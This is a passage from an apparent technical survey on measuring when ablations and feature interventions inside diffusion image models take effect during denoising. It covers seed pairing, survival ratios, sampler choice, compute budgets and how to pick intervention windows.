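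Experiments on real models usually report effects over windows of steps. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) uses adversarial prompts to test a method that suppresses unwanted concepts. Without the method, 69.8% of the prompts succeeded. Suppression at steps 0 to 5 of a 30-step run lowered the success rate by 31.9 percentage points, at steps 5 to 10 by 12.1 points, and at steps 20 to 30 by 2.3 points. Suppression at every step lowered it by 51.2 points, so the first window achieved 62% of the all-step reduction. The results for these windows do not show whether the effects of separate windows sum to the all-step effect, because they leave out steps 10 to 20.

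*Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) studies prompts in which one concept crowds out another. The researchers ablated one to three attention heads at a time, either over the whole run or over the early timesteps only. The contrast they had found between this failure and the copying of training images looked similar in both cases, which suggests that the heads' early activity accounts for much of the contrast. But they sorted images into broad outcome classes, and ablations over two different windows of timesteps can give similar proportions while altering different images.

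### Immediate effect, final effect and survival ratio

For an intervention at a single step, the *immediate effect* is the average distance between the altered and baseline states just after that step. The *final effect* is the average distance between the two finished images or latents. The *survival ratio* is the final effect divided by the immediate effect.

The ratio depends on how the software stores the state. So far, the state has been the image plus σ times unit noise, but many samplers store this divided by √(1 + σ²), which keeps its overall size roughly constant. In the Gaussian example, a displacement at σ = 8 on the deterministic path gave a ratio of 0.12. In the rescaled form the ratio is 1, so an experimenter using that form would report no self-correction where another would report strong self-correction. A paper that reports a survival ratio therefore needs to state the scaling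 and what the immediate effect refers to, since some researchers measure the clean prediction or the network's next output instead of the state.

Averaging across seeds causes a similar difficulty. If two seeds have immediate effects of 0.01 and 1 and final effects of 0.05 and 0.2, their ratios of final to immediate effect are 5 and 0.2. The mean of these ratios is 2.6, which looks like amplification, but dividing the mean final effect by the mean immediate effect gives about 0.25. The second calculation is usually safer because one seed's tiny immediate effect cannot dominate it, but it gives more weight to seeds with large immediate effects.

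A survival ratio is harder to compute for a concept. A segmentation network can find a tree in the finished image but may find nothing in the clean prediction at an early step, because that prediction is blurry. Researchers can still report the immediate effect as a distance and the final effect as both a distance and a change in the concept score. Dividing the change in concept score by the early distance would mix two different units.

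Two interventions of equal immediate size may also have different effects on the finished image. *ReState* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to remove an object from an image. At a single step, one run blocked the attention that flows from the object's region, while another moved the clean prediction in that region towards the background by the same Euclidean length. Both runs then continued without intervention. At the first step of two fast distilled models, SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, blocking attention had no measurable effect on the finished image, but the direct correction did. A survival ratio measured for one unit, or for random noise, therefore may not apply to another unit at the same step.

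### Seed pairing

In a paired experiment, the baseline and the intervened run share the starting noise and, with a stochastic sampler, every later noise draw.

Storing the noise for each step and reusing it ensures that the baseline and intervention runs receive the same noise. Setting the same random seed does not guarantee this, because if the intervention itself draws random numbers, for instance to pick control units, every later draw in that run changes. Researchers can check the pairing by forcing a unit to the value it would have had anyway. The image should then match the baseline, apart from rounding.

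Without pairing, a measurement of individual images can become meaningless. In the two-point example, a push from −0.05 to +0.05 at σ = 1 flipped 5% of stochastic runs when the draws matched. With independent draws, the two runs end at different points 50% of the time with or without the push, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about the intervention. Distances have the same problem, because the average distance between two unrelated images is large even without an intervention. A survival ratio computed from that distance does not measure the unit's effect.

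The average causal effect is more robust, because each of its two averages involves only one kind of run. Pairing affects its precision but not its expected value. Suppose the area covered by trees has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds, and an ablation reduces it by 2 points on average. With 100 seeds per condition, unpaired runs give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large to establish the effect. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, pairing reduces the standard error to 0.3 points. Unpaired runs would need about 2,200 seeds per condition to match that precision.

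Pairing is even more important when seeds are selected by their baseline image. A stochastic sampler may start from the same noise and produce a tree on one run but not on the next. If a researcher keeps only the seeds that produced a tree and reruns them with fresh sampling noise, some trees will disappear without any ablation.

Probability theorists call the use of identical noise in two processes *synchronous coupling*. *Semantic Editing with Coupled Stochastic Differential Equations* (Zhang and Scott, 2025) applies it to image editing, so the original and edited runs differ only through their prompts. For one-dimensional processes, this coupling minimises a form of average squared distance between the runs, provided that neither run uses information about the other's future. Images have many dimensions, so this result does not guarantee that the paired images differ as little as possible.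 Reflection coupling instead mirrors one run's noise along the line between the two states. Switching to it leaves the average causal effect unchanged but alters the distance within every image pair. A paper that reports survival ratios under a stochastic sampler should therefore describe the coupling.

Pairing is possible even for a real photograph, which has no recorded seed. *The Blessing of Randomness* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes Cycle-SDE, a procedure that adds noise to the photograph in stages and then solves for the draws that would make a stochastic sampler retrace those stages. A researcher can replay the draws with a unit ablated. Self-correction still occurs when the draws are fixed, as Nie and colleagues prove that the gap between the distributions of edited and unedited runs still shrinks.

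### Reporting the spread

A mean effect is enough when an intervention changes all images by similar amounts. If it removes a concept, such as a tree, from a few images and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean doesn't match the effect on any of them. The fraction of seeds that lose the concept, or a histogram of the paired differences, shows this unevenness. The spread also matters when applying the result to a particular image.

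Seeds and prompts contribute separately to the uncertainty. If effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points and between seeds of one prompt with a standard deviation of 3, then 100 prompts with one seed each give a standard error of 0.5 points. Ten prompts with ten seeds each take the same compute but give a standard error of 1.3. With only one seed per prompt, however, a researcher cannot separate the two sources of variation. Fifty prompts with two seeds each make this possible, with a standard error of 0.64.

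Lee and colleagues tested their image-level differences by randomly flipping the signs 10,000 times, which suits paired data. But they used the same seed for every image, so the test covers variation between images, not between noise draws.

With enough pairs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wu and Summa compared paired images for 553 prompts and treated changes below 0.002 in their text-alignment score as practically equivalent. They based this margin on the variation between seeds and the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppressing the five most attended tokens per head in one layer raised the score by 0.0011 (p = 0.01), so the change was probably real but too small to matter by their standard.

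### Resampled noise in robot planning

The most direct measurements of survival come from robotics, where Lakhani and colleagues studied diffusion models that generate movements instead of images. One plans paths through a two-dimensional maze (Maze2D). Another plans the motion of a robot arm, with or without an added term that steers it away from penalized motions. Two more, a transformer and a convolutional network, control an agent that pushes a block (PushT). All use a stochastic sampler.

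For each baseline run, the researchers replaced the noise added at one step with a fresh draw, keeping the starting noise, the task and all other draws the same. They then measured the distance between the new final output and the baseline's. They used ten baselines per task, 10 to 50 replacement draws per step, and ten tasks per configuration, except for the guided arm planner, which had five tasks. In Maze2D they probed 114 of the 256 steps and interpolated the rest.

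Their survival ratio is the mean final distance divided by the mean distance between the network's first predictions after the replacement. These predictions are averages for the next state, so the ratio is not directly comparable with one based on the state itself.

| Configuration | Steps | Fate of early changes | Steps with the largest final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 256 | Some roughly preserved or amplified | Early, with broad peaks |
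| Arm planner, without cost guidance | 25 | Strongly attenuated | Early |
| Arm planner, with cost guidance | 25 | Almost the same profile | Early |
| PushT, transformer | 100 | Reduced by several orders of magnitude | Very late |
| PushT, convolutional network | 100 | Reduced by several orders of magnitude | Late, with more variation between episodes |

A step with a low survival ratio can still be important, so researchers should report both the survival ratio and the final effect. In the arm planner, early changes shrank a great deal but still affected the output more than late ones, because they were much larger to begin with.

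The main source of variation between runs also differed between models. Lakhani and colleagues measured the shortest stretch of consecutive steps that contains a given share of the total effect. In Maze2D and PushT, its length varied more between noise draws for the same task than between tasks. In the arm planner without guidance, it varied 5 to 10 times more between tasks than between noise draws. The best way to split a fixed budget between tasks and seeds therefore depends on the model.

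The researchers also tested whether their single-step profiles predicted the effect of a longer intervention. In the guided arm planner, they multiplied the noise by four over five consecutive steps. This raised the diversity of successful plans by 4.30 at the steps with the largest measured effect, by 0.39 in the middle of the run and by 0.03 at the opposite end. In the PushT transformer, where they doubled the noise over ten steps, the corresponding increases were 194.5, 1.3 and 2.1, though the first had a standard deviation of 221 between tasks. So single-step measurements can locate a useful window even if their sum does not equal the window's effect.

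Lakhani and colleagues replaced random noise and did not measure the effect of any unit. Random noise points in no particular direction, while an ablation pushes the state in a direction that depends on the unit. Their models' outputs are also much smaller than images, with 20 or 32 numbers in a PushT action sequence. Lakhani and colleagues don't identify why the profiles differ between models, which vary in task, architecture, training and noise schedule all at once. The same procedure can be applied to images, with a unit ablation in place of the new noise draw. The results are a reason not to assume that early interventions always matter most, or that their effects always vanish.

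### Samplers that correct errors on purpose

An ablation acts as an error in sampling, and researchers have designed some samplers to remove errors. The stochastic sampler by Karras and colleagues temporarily raises the noise level at each step, which they call "churn". The new noise is never stronger than the noise already present. Repeatedly adding and removing noise pulls the state back towards what is typical at that noise level, whatever earlier steps did to it.

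Karras and colleagues also found that too much churn gradually erased detail and oversaturated the colours, so they limited it to a middle range of noise levels and tuned its strength separately for each model. They needed less churn as their networks improved. With their best training method, CIFAR-10 images looked best without any, although the more varied ImageNet images still benefited. An attribution study that uses churn should report its strength and range, since a unit's measured effect depends on both. The unit also runs at the raised noise level rather than the scheduled one.

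Flow-matching models can use a similar sampler. In the version from *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), each deterministic step overshoots to a lower noise level, and the sampler then adds noise to return to the intended one. At a middle noise level, the new noise changes the fine detail that the model has yet to generate and leaves the coarse content in place. A stochastic sampler may therefore erase an ablation's effect on texture but keep its effect on layout.

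Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) take the idea further in *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes*. Their method runs a deterministic sampler down to a low noise level, adds a large amount of noise at once, and runs the sampler down again, sometimes repeating the cycle several times. On CIFAR-10, Restart matched the image quality of the best earlier stochastic sampler with a tenth of the steps. In their theoretical upper bound on the final error, each cycle multiplies the term for earlier error by a factor below 1, while the bound for a deterministic sampler has no such factor.

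In one of its CIFAR-10 settings, Restart raises the noise level from 0.05 back to 0.3. For Gaussian data, a cycle of this size multiplies a displacement by 0.96 in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.35 where the standard deviation is 0.1. After three cycles, 88% of the displacement remains in the first direction and 4% in the second. Restart at low noise levels would therefore hide a unit's effect on fine detail far more than its effect on large, variable features of the image.

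Whether fresh noise reduces an error can depend on when the error occurs. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Optimal Choice for Generative Processes in Diffusion Models*, analysed an error in the network's output that lasts only an instant, a close theoretical analogue of a single-step ablation. If the error occurs in the middle of generation, its effect on the distribution of outputs falls exponentially as the sampler adds more noise. If it occurs at the very end, the deterministic sampler does better. The ranking of early and late steps can therefore change with the sampler, even for the same network and unit.

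Comparisons of image edits support the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues made stochastic versions of deterministic methods for filling in missing regions and translating images, and these gave consistently better results. *Coupled Diffusion Sampling for Training-Free Multi-View Image Editing* (2025) describes an intervention in which two runs pull each other's latents closer together at every step. With a deterministic sampler, the output was the average of the two samples, while with a stochastic one, the model could correct the parts of the pull that led away from realistic images. This comparison is visual, but it suggests that sampler noise can also counter a pull that recurs throughout the run.

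The appropriate sampler for a claim about a deployed system is the one the system uses. If the claim is about the network, it helps to measure the main effects under both a deterministic and a stochastic sampler, with the same steps and guidance. If an effect appears only under the deterministic sampler, the noise that the stochastic sampler adds at later steps is probably helping to remove it.

### The cost of a full measurement

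Suppose a layer has 1,280 channels, and a researcher wants the single-step effect of ablating each channel at each of 50 steps, averaged over 100 pairs of a prompt and a seed. An ablation at step 1 requires 50 network passes. An ablation at step 50 requires only one, if the researcher has saved the baseline state at that point. For one channel and one prompt–seed pair, the total is

50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 passes.

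Ablating 1,280 channels one step at a time over 100 pairs takes about 163 million passes, compared with 128,000 for a one-step model. At an illustrative speed of 20 passes per second, the first takes 94 days and the second less than two hours. Classifier-free guidance doubles the 163 million, and using a dictionary of 5,120 features instead of the 1,280 channels quadruples it. The baseline images add only 5,000 passes. Ablating each channel at all steps together takes 6.4 million passes, because each channel needs one full run per pair instead of 50 partial ones.

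Exhaustive scans are feasible only at a coarser level than single channels. *Meltdown* (2026), a study of a failure in 3D diffusion transformers, replaced one internal activation at a time with its value from another run. Each activation was the entire output of some part of a block. The scan covered 19 activations in each of 32 blocks at each of 8 steps, or 4,864 replacements per seed, but used only three seeds. The paper found a single combination of block and step at which one component of the block controlled the failure without damaging the shape.

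A researcher can screen channels before measuring them. One possible plan starts with 64 groups of 20 channels and ablates each group at every step for all 100 pairs, which takes 320,000 passes. The eight groups with the largest effects contain 160 channels. Ablating these one by one at every step for 20 pairs takes 160,000 passes. The researcher then ablates the 20 channels with the largest effects at a single step per run, testing every fifth step for 100 pairs, which takes 550,000 passes. The whole plan takes about 1 million passes, less than 1% of the full scan.

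Screening can miss units. Two channels with opposite effects may cancel within a group, but regrouping the channels at random and repeating the first stage helps with this. A channel that promotes a concept early but suppresses it late may show no all-step effect, so it helps to add a few window ablations. Ablating 20 channels at once may also damage the image so badly that every group appears important.

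Filtering channels by immediate effect takes less compute, since each ablation needs only one pass. Testing all 1,280 channels at five noise levels for 20 pairs takes 128,000 passes. If an ablation leaves the network's output exactly unchanged, its single-step final effect must be zero. A small immediate effect doesn't justify dropping a channel, because later steps may enlarge it. Gradients can also serve as an approximate filter.

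To choose the steps, a researcher could first apply the method of Lakhani and colleagues to the image model, resampling the noise at one step at a time. With one replacement per step and 100 pairs, this takes 127,500 passes and produces a profile that can be used for every unit. The profile can guide where to sample more densely, but a unit may push in a direction that persists even when random noise does not.

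The final estimates need prompts and seeds that were not used in screening. With 1,280 channels and 50 steps, there are 64,000 channel-step combinations to test, and at a 5% significance level about 3,200 would pass by chance if no channel had any effect. Chance also tends to inflate the largest effects measured in a screen, so the top channels' estimates from the screening images are too large on average.

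## Choosing the denoising steps at which to intervene

A researcher who cannot ablate a unit at each step separately has to choose which steps to test first. Experiments on whole network components, dictionary features and prompts offer some guidance. In most of them, the position and identity of objects can only be changed fairly early, but the results for style conflict. The effective range of steps also depends on the model, the surrounding scene and the kind of intervention.

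### Removing large parts of a U-Net

In *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of the Unet in Diffusion Models*, Prasad, Chen and colleagues (2023) switched off much larger pieces than single units. They used GLIDE, an early text-to-image model that makes a 64 × 64 image in 100 steps. For each of 100 prompts, they compared an untouched image with an altered one from the same seed, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They counted values below 0.8 as a visible difference.

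Skipping one denoising step barely changed the image. Skipping five in a row near the start changed its content, while skipping five near the end mostly left noise in it. Zeroing the output of the U-Net's two deepest blocks for five steps also changed the content early on, but had little effect after about the first 30 steps. Larger groups of blocks mattered for longer, and zeroing the eight deepest had little effect only after about 40 steps. Late in the run, removing the topmost skip connections, which carry fine detail across the U-Net, left the image noisy but didn't change its content.

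Prasad and colleagues also varied the width of the window. Starting from the points where the deep blocks had become dispensable, they could remove these blocks for up to seven consecutive steps before similarity fell below 0.8. After leaving 15 to 20 steps untouched, they could remove the blocks for another seven. Too narrow a window may therefore show no effect where a slightly wider one shows a clear effect.

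These results can help with screening. If removing a whole block over some window leaves the image almost unchanged, the block's individual channels are unlikely to matter much in that window, unless their effects cancel. But structural similarity compares whole images, so it drops when a dog moves sideways and may barely change when a small but important object disappears.

### Layout and style in Stable Diffusion 1.4

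The most detailed comparison of denoising stages for dictionary features comes from Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 deterministic steps, on a time scale where t = 1 is pure noise and t = 0 is the finished image. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at t = 1, 0.5 and 0, each with 5,120 features, and labelled each feature with the objects on which it tended to activate.

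Using these labels, they tried to predict where each object in the prompt would appear in the finished image. Features from the U-Net's middle block at the first step, when the clean prediction shows nothing recognisable, gave masks with an average intersection over union of about 0.26. The masks improved until the middle of the run and then levelled off. The 0.26 is hard to judge alone, because a mask covering the entire picture would score 0.26 for any object that fills 26% of it. The example masks are more persuasive, because the people, trees and ground in them are roughly where they later appear in the image.

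A layout can still change after it becomes readable from the activations. Tinaz and colleagues tested this by trying to confine an object to one quarter of the image. They took the directions of all features labelled with the object, added them inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They did this in an early stage (t from 1 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a final stage (below 0.2), using the dictionary for each stage. In the quantitative test, which used ten objects and four quarters, they counted an edit as successful if the object's centre of mass lay in the intended quarter, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

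For style, they added one feature's direction everywhere in the image. They used 1,000 prompts and features for a cartoon look, sea and sand, and paintings. An edit counted as successful if it raised the image's similarity to the concept as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. They also measured LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images.

| Stage | Object in intended quarter | Successful style edits | Mean gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance from original |
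|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The appendix's running text swaps the early and final success rates for style; the values above follow its table.)

Early layout edits clearly worked. Tinaz and colleagues treat the middle-stage rate of 35% as no better than chance, but whether that is right depends on the number of images. With one image for each of the 40 combinations of object and quarter, 35% is within ordinary variation around the 25% expected by chance. With ten images each, it would be more than four standard errors above chance, so edits would still have a weak effect in the middle stage. In one of their examples, an attempt to move a book at this stage left it in place and turned a teacup in the target area into a second book. An object's identity can apparently still change after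 the layout has settled.

The style success rates need careful interpretation, because an edit that changed the image at random would raise CLIP similarity about half the time. The final stage has a higher success rate than the early one, although its edits altered little beyond texture. The size of the similarity gain separates the stages better, since it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the early or final one. Early style edits changed the image most, but at every strength the researchers tried, they rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style.

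The layout edits differed in strength as well as timing, so the differences in their results may not all be due to timing. The strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage, multiplied by the size of the local feature activations. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early stage needed a large value because part of the signal bypasses the edited block. Middle-stage edits already distorted the image at 400, so a tenfold increase would probably have damaged it further without moving the object. Timing is a less certain explanation for the final-stage failure, because those edits had a quarter of the early strength and caused only small local changes.

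The style edits used different units at different stages because each timestep has its own dictionary. The researchers matched the cartoon feature at t = 0.5 with the feature at t = 1 whose labels were closest in meaning. The early features were also less distinct, with an average similarity between the labels of different features of 0.433 at the first step and 0.344 at the last. Early style edits may have failed because the network does not determine style at that point, or because the early dictionary contains no distinct feature for a cartoon look.

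### Suppressing the same features early and late

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) avoided both difficulties by using the same features at the same strength in two windows. The model was FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that generates an image in four steps and processes text and image in separate streams in the first part of the network. The units are features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. One transcoder covers all four steps, so a feature is the same unit at every step.

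One experiment multiplied the activations of a small group of text-stream features that activate on the word "cat" by −30, either at steps 0 and 1 or at steps 2 and 3. This reverses and enlarges the activations, a much harsher intervention than setting them to zero. The test used 12 prompts with three seeds each, and annotators who did not know the condition judged whether the cat had disappeared.

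Suppression at the first two steps removed the cat in 26 of 36 images (72.2%), while suppression at the last two removed it in none. If the 36 images in each condition are independent, the 95% intervals are about 56 to 84% for early suppression and 0 to about 10% for late suppression. But each prompt was used with three seeds, and a prompt that makes the cat hard to remove with one seed probably does so with the others. In the worst case, all three outcomes for each prompt would be identical, leaving only 12 independent observations per condition and widening the intervals to about 44 to 90% and 0 to 24%. Even these intervals do not overlap, so the difference between early and late suppression does not depend on assuming independence. The labels also seem reliable, since a vision-language model agreed with the annotators on 94% of the 72 images.

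The late result applies to features in the text stream, whose share of influence falls steeply over the four steps in the same study's attribution graphs. A cat feature in the image stream might still have an effect at step 2. The test also had no condition that suppressed the features at all four steps. Mazur and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with prompts such as "a room without a cat", which usually produced a cat anyway. When they suppressed cat features at −30 in all four steps, none of the 80 images contained a cat. The prompts differ too much to compare this result directly with the 72.2%, but late suppression might add to the effect of early suppression even though it does nothing alone.

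A single illustration with watercolour features showed the same pattern. Suppressing the features early removed the style, while suppressing them late did not visibly change the picture. This fits poorly with a simple rule that layout comes first and style in the middle. However, the early window covered two of the four steps, or half the run, which would include all of Tinaz and colleagues' early stage and part of their middle one, so the result cannot separate the two stages.

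### Switching the prompt partway through

Prompts allow a much broader survey, because the researcher does not have to find a unit first. Sammani and colleagues switch from a neutral prompt to one that adds a concept during denoising, then use a vision-language model to check whether the finished image shows that concept. The *concept insertion success* for a given switching point is the share of seeds for which it does. Measuring it for a switch at each step gives a curve that is high for early switches and low for late ones.

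They drew such curves for about 800 concept descriptions, which place each concept in eight contexts, with 100 seeds per curve. The models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. They summarised each curve by the last point at which a switch still succeeded in 50% or 70% of seeds, on a scale from 1 (noise) to 0 (finished image).

Style, season, weather, time of day and colour were fixed first, followed by age and gender in the middle of the run. Ethnicity was fixed later than these in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and accessories such as glasses tended to be fixed last. In SDXL, a switch that added an accessory succeeded 70% of the time with 53% of the run left, and still succeeded half the time with 41% left. These two points are about five of SDXL's 40 steps apart, so a ten-step window can easily span the whole transition.

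The models trained with flow matching, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, generally settled concepts earlier and more abruptly. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 50% point was 0.69 for physical traits and 0.53 for accessories. Some of the difference between models may come from the scale, which measures position in each model's own range of timesteps. Two models can have different amounts of noise left at the same position. Comparing them by noise level would show how much of the difference remains.

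The finding that style is fixed early seems to contradict Tinaz and colleagues, who could change it in the middle of denoising. In SDXL, switching the prompt at the halfway point almost never gave a bowl of fruit a new style, although a later switch could still work for a kitchen interior. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Adding a feature's direction at a chosen strength changes the activations directly and may have a stronger effect than any change of prompt. One study counts a slight rise in CLIP similarity as success, while the other requires a vision-language model to recognise the style. Tinaz and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is not among the five models tested with prompt switching. The timing of style will remain unsettled until someone tests both interventions on the same model with the same measure.

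Context shifted the curves for the same concept. In SDXL, a switch could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, while the order was reversed for a teenager. Medical scrubs had a longer window in a hospital than in the street, while the reverse held for a suit. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, generally required an early switch. A plausible reason is that later steps pull an ambiguous state towards what normally occurs in such a scene, so an unlikely concept needs more time to form. Averaging over contexts would hide these differences. A researcher who finds the best window for "horse" on countryside prompts may miss the effect of the same unit indoors.

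Concepts introduced together mostly behaved as they did separately. One exception was the pair "female" and "sketch", which could be introduced later together than either could alone.

The curves are fairly stable. Four vision-language models gave similar results in one test category, and rewording the prompts changed the height of the curves more than their timing. When the neutral prompt often produced the concept anyway, Sammani and colleagues used guidance to steer the first part of the run away from it. This ensures a neutral starting point, but it could bias the curves by making the concept harder to insert than in ordinary generation.

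#### Why deletion is less stable than insertion

Sammani and colleagues also switched the prompt in reverse, from "an old person" to "a person", and recorded when the switch could still remove the concept. Deletion tended to fail considerably earlier than insertion, and its curves varied more with the concept and prompt. They therefore kept insertion as their main measure.

They give two explanations. First, a run that starts with the concept in its prompt moves towards it from the first step, so removing the concept later means reversing changes already made. Second, concepts differ in what their absence means, since "night" has to be replaced by another time of day, whereas glasses can simply be missing.

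The prompts are also asymmetric. Switching to "an old person" pushes the image towards old age, but switching to "a person" only removes that push, because an old face also fits the new prompt. Similarly, ablating a unit to zero removes its contribution without adding an opposite one. Ablation may therefore stop being able to remove an object earlier in the denoising process than an insertion curve suggests.

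### What a prompt switch can establish about one unit

Switching to a new prompt changes many units at once, because the prompt enters the network through every layer that reads text. The new prompt also remains in use for all the steps that follow. Suppose insertion succeeds in 80% of seeds when the prompt is switched at step 10 and in 60% when it is switched at step 15. The 20-point difference is the effect of using the new prompt at steps 10 to 14, given that it is also used at every later step. Using it at those five steps alone could have a much smaller effect.

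The curve gives a range of steps to try first when intervening on a single unit. If changing the prompt after step 30 can no longer add a tree, a unit that passes on information from the text probably has little influence on trees by then. A direct intervention might still succeed, because it can force an activation to values that no prompt produces, or act on image features that no longer depend on the text. A successful prompt switch does not show that any particular unit was responsible, because the switch changes hundreds of units at once.

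Two further experiments can connect the switch to a unit. In one, the researcher keeps the neutral prompt but replaces only the unit's activations with those from the switched run. If a tree appears, this change in the unit is sufficient to produce it. In the other, the researcher still switches the prompt but holds the unit at its values from the neutral run. If the tree doesn't appear, the switch's effect depends on the unit. Both experiments require using the same seed in every run and recording the unit's activations at each step.

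Yeung and colleagues use prompt switches to check whether their features locate events in time. They change the prompt at a known step, pick out the few features whose activations change most, and test whether those features' time profiles identify that step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the profiles did identify it. This shows that the features track when the new content enters, but not whether removing them would keep the content out.

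### A procedure for finding the window

A unit's activity can also suggest where to place the first intervention windows. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), steering a feature only at the steps where it was active gave subtly but consistently better pictures than steering it at every step. They looked less washed out and contained more recognisable objects. But activity is weak evidence of influence, so the initial sweep should still cover the whole run.

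For a 50-step sampler, five windows of ten steps are a practical start. Ablating one window at a time can miss a unit's effect if its activity at other steps compensates, so it helps to also ablate from the start to a window boundary and from a boundary to the end. In an invented example, ablating a unit at every step lowers the share of images with a tree by 60 percentage points.

| Boundary after step | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
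|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated up to the boundary | 5 | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| Ablated only after the boundary | 45 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows the unit's effect better than ablations in five separate windows would. If those lowered the share by 5, 10, 10, 1 and 0 points, the total of 26 points would suggest a weak unit. In the table, an ablation that starts after step 20 is mostly too late, while one that stops at step 20 lets the later steps restore many of the trees. The important range therefore seems to be about steps 11 to 30. The researcher would next ablate exactly that range, then move each end by five steps, and by one or two where the effect changes quickly.

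The sweep takes little compute if the researcher saves intermediate states. An ablation up to step 20 and one up to step 30 share their first 20 passes, and an ablation that begins after step 20 can start from the state saved at that step in the run without ablation. All 12 windows then take 310 network passes per prompt–seed pair. Without guidance, 100 pairs take 31,000 passes, or about 26 minutes at the speed assumed earlier.

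Windows with equal numbers of steps cover unequal ranges of noise. With the schedule that Karras and colleagues recommend, the boundaries of the five windows lie at noise levels of about 80, 24, 5.5, 0.85, 0.07 and 0. The noise level falls by a factor of a little over 4 in the second window and about 13 in the fourth. Other schedules divide the range differently. A result stated for "steps 11 to 30" therefore means little for another sampler, but it can be tested there if the range is given as "from σ = 24 to σ = 0.85".

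#### Strength and controls

Adding or subtracting a feature requires choosing a strength, unlike zeroing a unit, and the effect of a badly chosen strength can be mistaken for an effect of timing. Xu and colleagues' rescaling keeps the relative strength equal across steps, but increasing that strength does not always improve the result. For one of their features, going from 15% to 30% of the typical activation length brought no gain in the target region and nearly doubled the change outside it.

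The usable range of strengths can be narrow. Mazur and colleagues moved objects from left to right by amplifying the features for one word and reversing those for the other. At strength 3, the composition stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At strength 10, the object moved in 85%, and at strength 30, 59 of 80 images were degraded beyond recognition. A researcher who tested only strengths 3 and 30 would have concluded that these features do not control position. It is therefore worth testing at least two or three strengths in every window of a sweep, especially in windows that appear to have no effect.

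A sweep also needs a control, because early changes tend to alter the whole image. When Sammani and colleagues edited images by switching the prompt during denoising, the average CLIP similarity to the original was 0.93 for switches at the point where insertion succeeds in 30% of seeds, and 0.77 at the earlier point where it succeeds in 90%. They found the best compromise between adding the concept and preserving the rest of the image at success rates of 50 to 70%. In an ablation study, a unit may seem to control trees early in the run even though any disturbance of that size would have rearranged the scene and removed some of them.

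The remedy is to repeat the sweep with other units of similar activity, or with random directions of the same length, and compare the curves. If the controls have the same curve as the chosen unit, the curve reflects the model's general sensitivity at each step and is not evidence about the unit. Mazur and colleagues included such a control in an experiment on reflections in water. They suppressed two features that their analysis had ranked as unimportant, in the same layer and at the same strength as the reflection feature, and none of the 85 images changed.

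#### Reporting the curve

Reporting only the window of denoising steps with the largest effect hides whether the effect fades gradually or stops abruptly. It also overstates the effect, because picking the largest of several noisy measurements favors those inflated by chance, as it does when picking the top channels in a screen. Plotting the effect across all windows, measured on new prompts and seeds, avoids both problems. The plot should give an uncertainty interval for each point and show the change in the rest of the image alongside the change in the concept.

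The confidence intervals also limit how precisely a researcher can locate a boundary. With 100 seeds, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 40 to 60%. If the curve falls by 5 points per step, the 50% crossing is uncertain by about two steps in either direction, so testing every step adds little. Sammani and colleagues note that sparser switching points are enough when the results are averaged over many seeds. It is usually better to use the same compute to test more prompts, given how much the context can move the curve.

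A model with four steps has only 15 possible sets of steps at which to ablate a unit, so a researcher can test them all without such a search.

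## Interpreting an ablation that leaves the image unchanged

An ablation that leaves the finished image unchanged does not by itself show that the unit is irrelevant. Other parts of the network may make up for the missing unit within the same pass, or the information may reach the output by a route that bypasses it. Later steps may remove the change the ablation causes. The image may also have changed in a way the chosen measure cannot detect.

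Before considering these explanations, a researcher should check that nothing else altered the run and that the ablation took place. Wu and Summa checked both in Stable Diffusion 3. 100 images generated with their intervention code installed but switched off matched their baselines pixel for pixel. Switching the code on reduced the share of attention that layer 12 gave to the most attended token from 9.47% to below 0.001%.

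### Separating the five explanations

The most useful extra measurement is the change in the clean prediction at the first intervened step. The ablated and unablated runs enter that step with the same noisy state, so any difference in the prediction comes from the ablation alone. The researcher can compare this difference with the change in the final image.

| Explanation | Clean prediction right after the ablation | Final image | Test |
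|---|---|---|---|
| The network does not use the unit at this step | Unchanged | Unchanged | The prediction stays the same even if the researcher also freezes or ablates other components |
| Other components compensate within the pass | Little change | Little change | Freezing those components at their baseline values makes the change appear |
| The signal takes another route | Little change | Little change | Ablating both routes together has an effect, but freezing the other route does not |
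| Later steps correct the change | Clear change | Little change | The two runs converge from step to step |
| The measure is too coarse | Usually a clear change | Pixels change, the score does not | A finer measure detects the change |

"Little change" needs a reference, because ablating almost any active unit alters the prediction slightly. Ablating other units with similar activity provides one.

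The clean prediction also has to change in the relevant way, since later steps may have corrected only a change in texture. To check whether the ablation affected a tree, the researcher can compute the clean prediction from the same noisy state with and without "tree" in the prompt, then measure how far the ablation moves the prediction along the difference between those two predictions.

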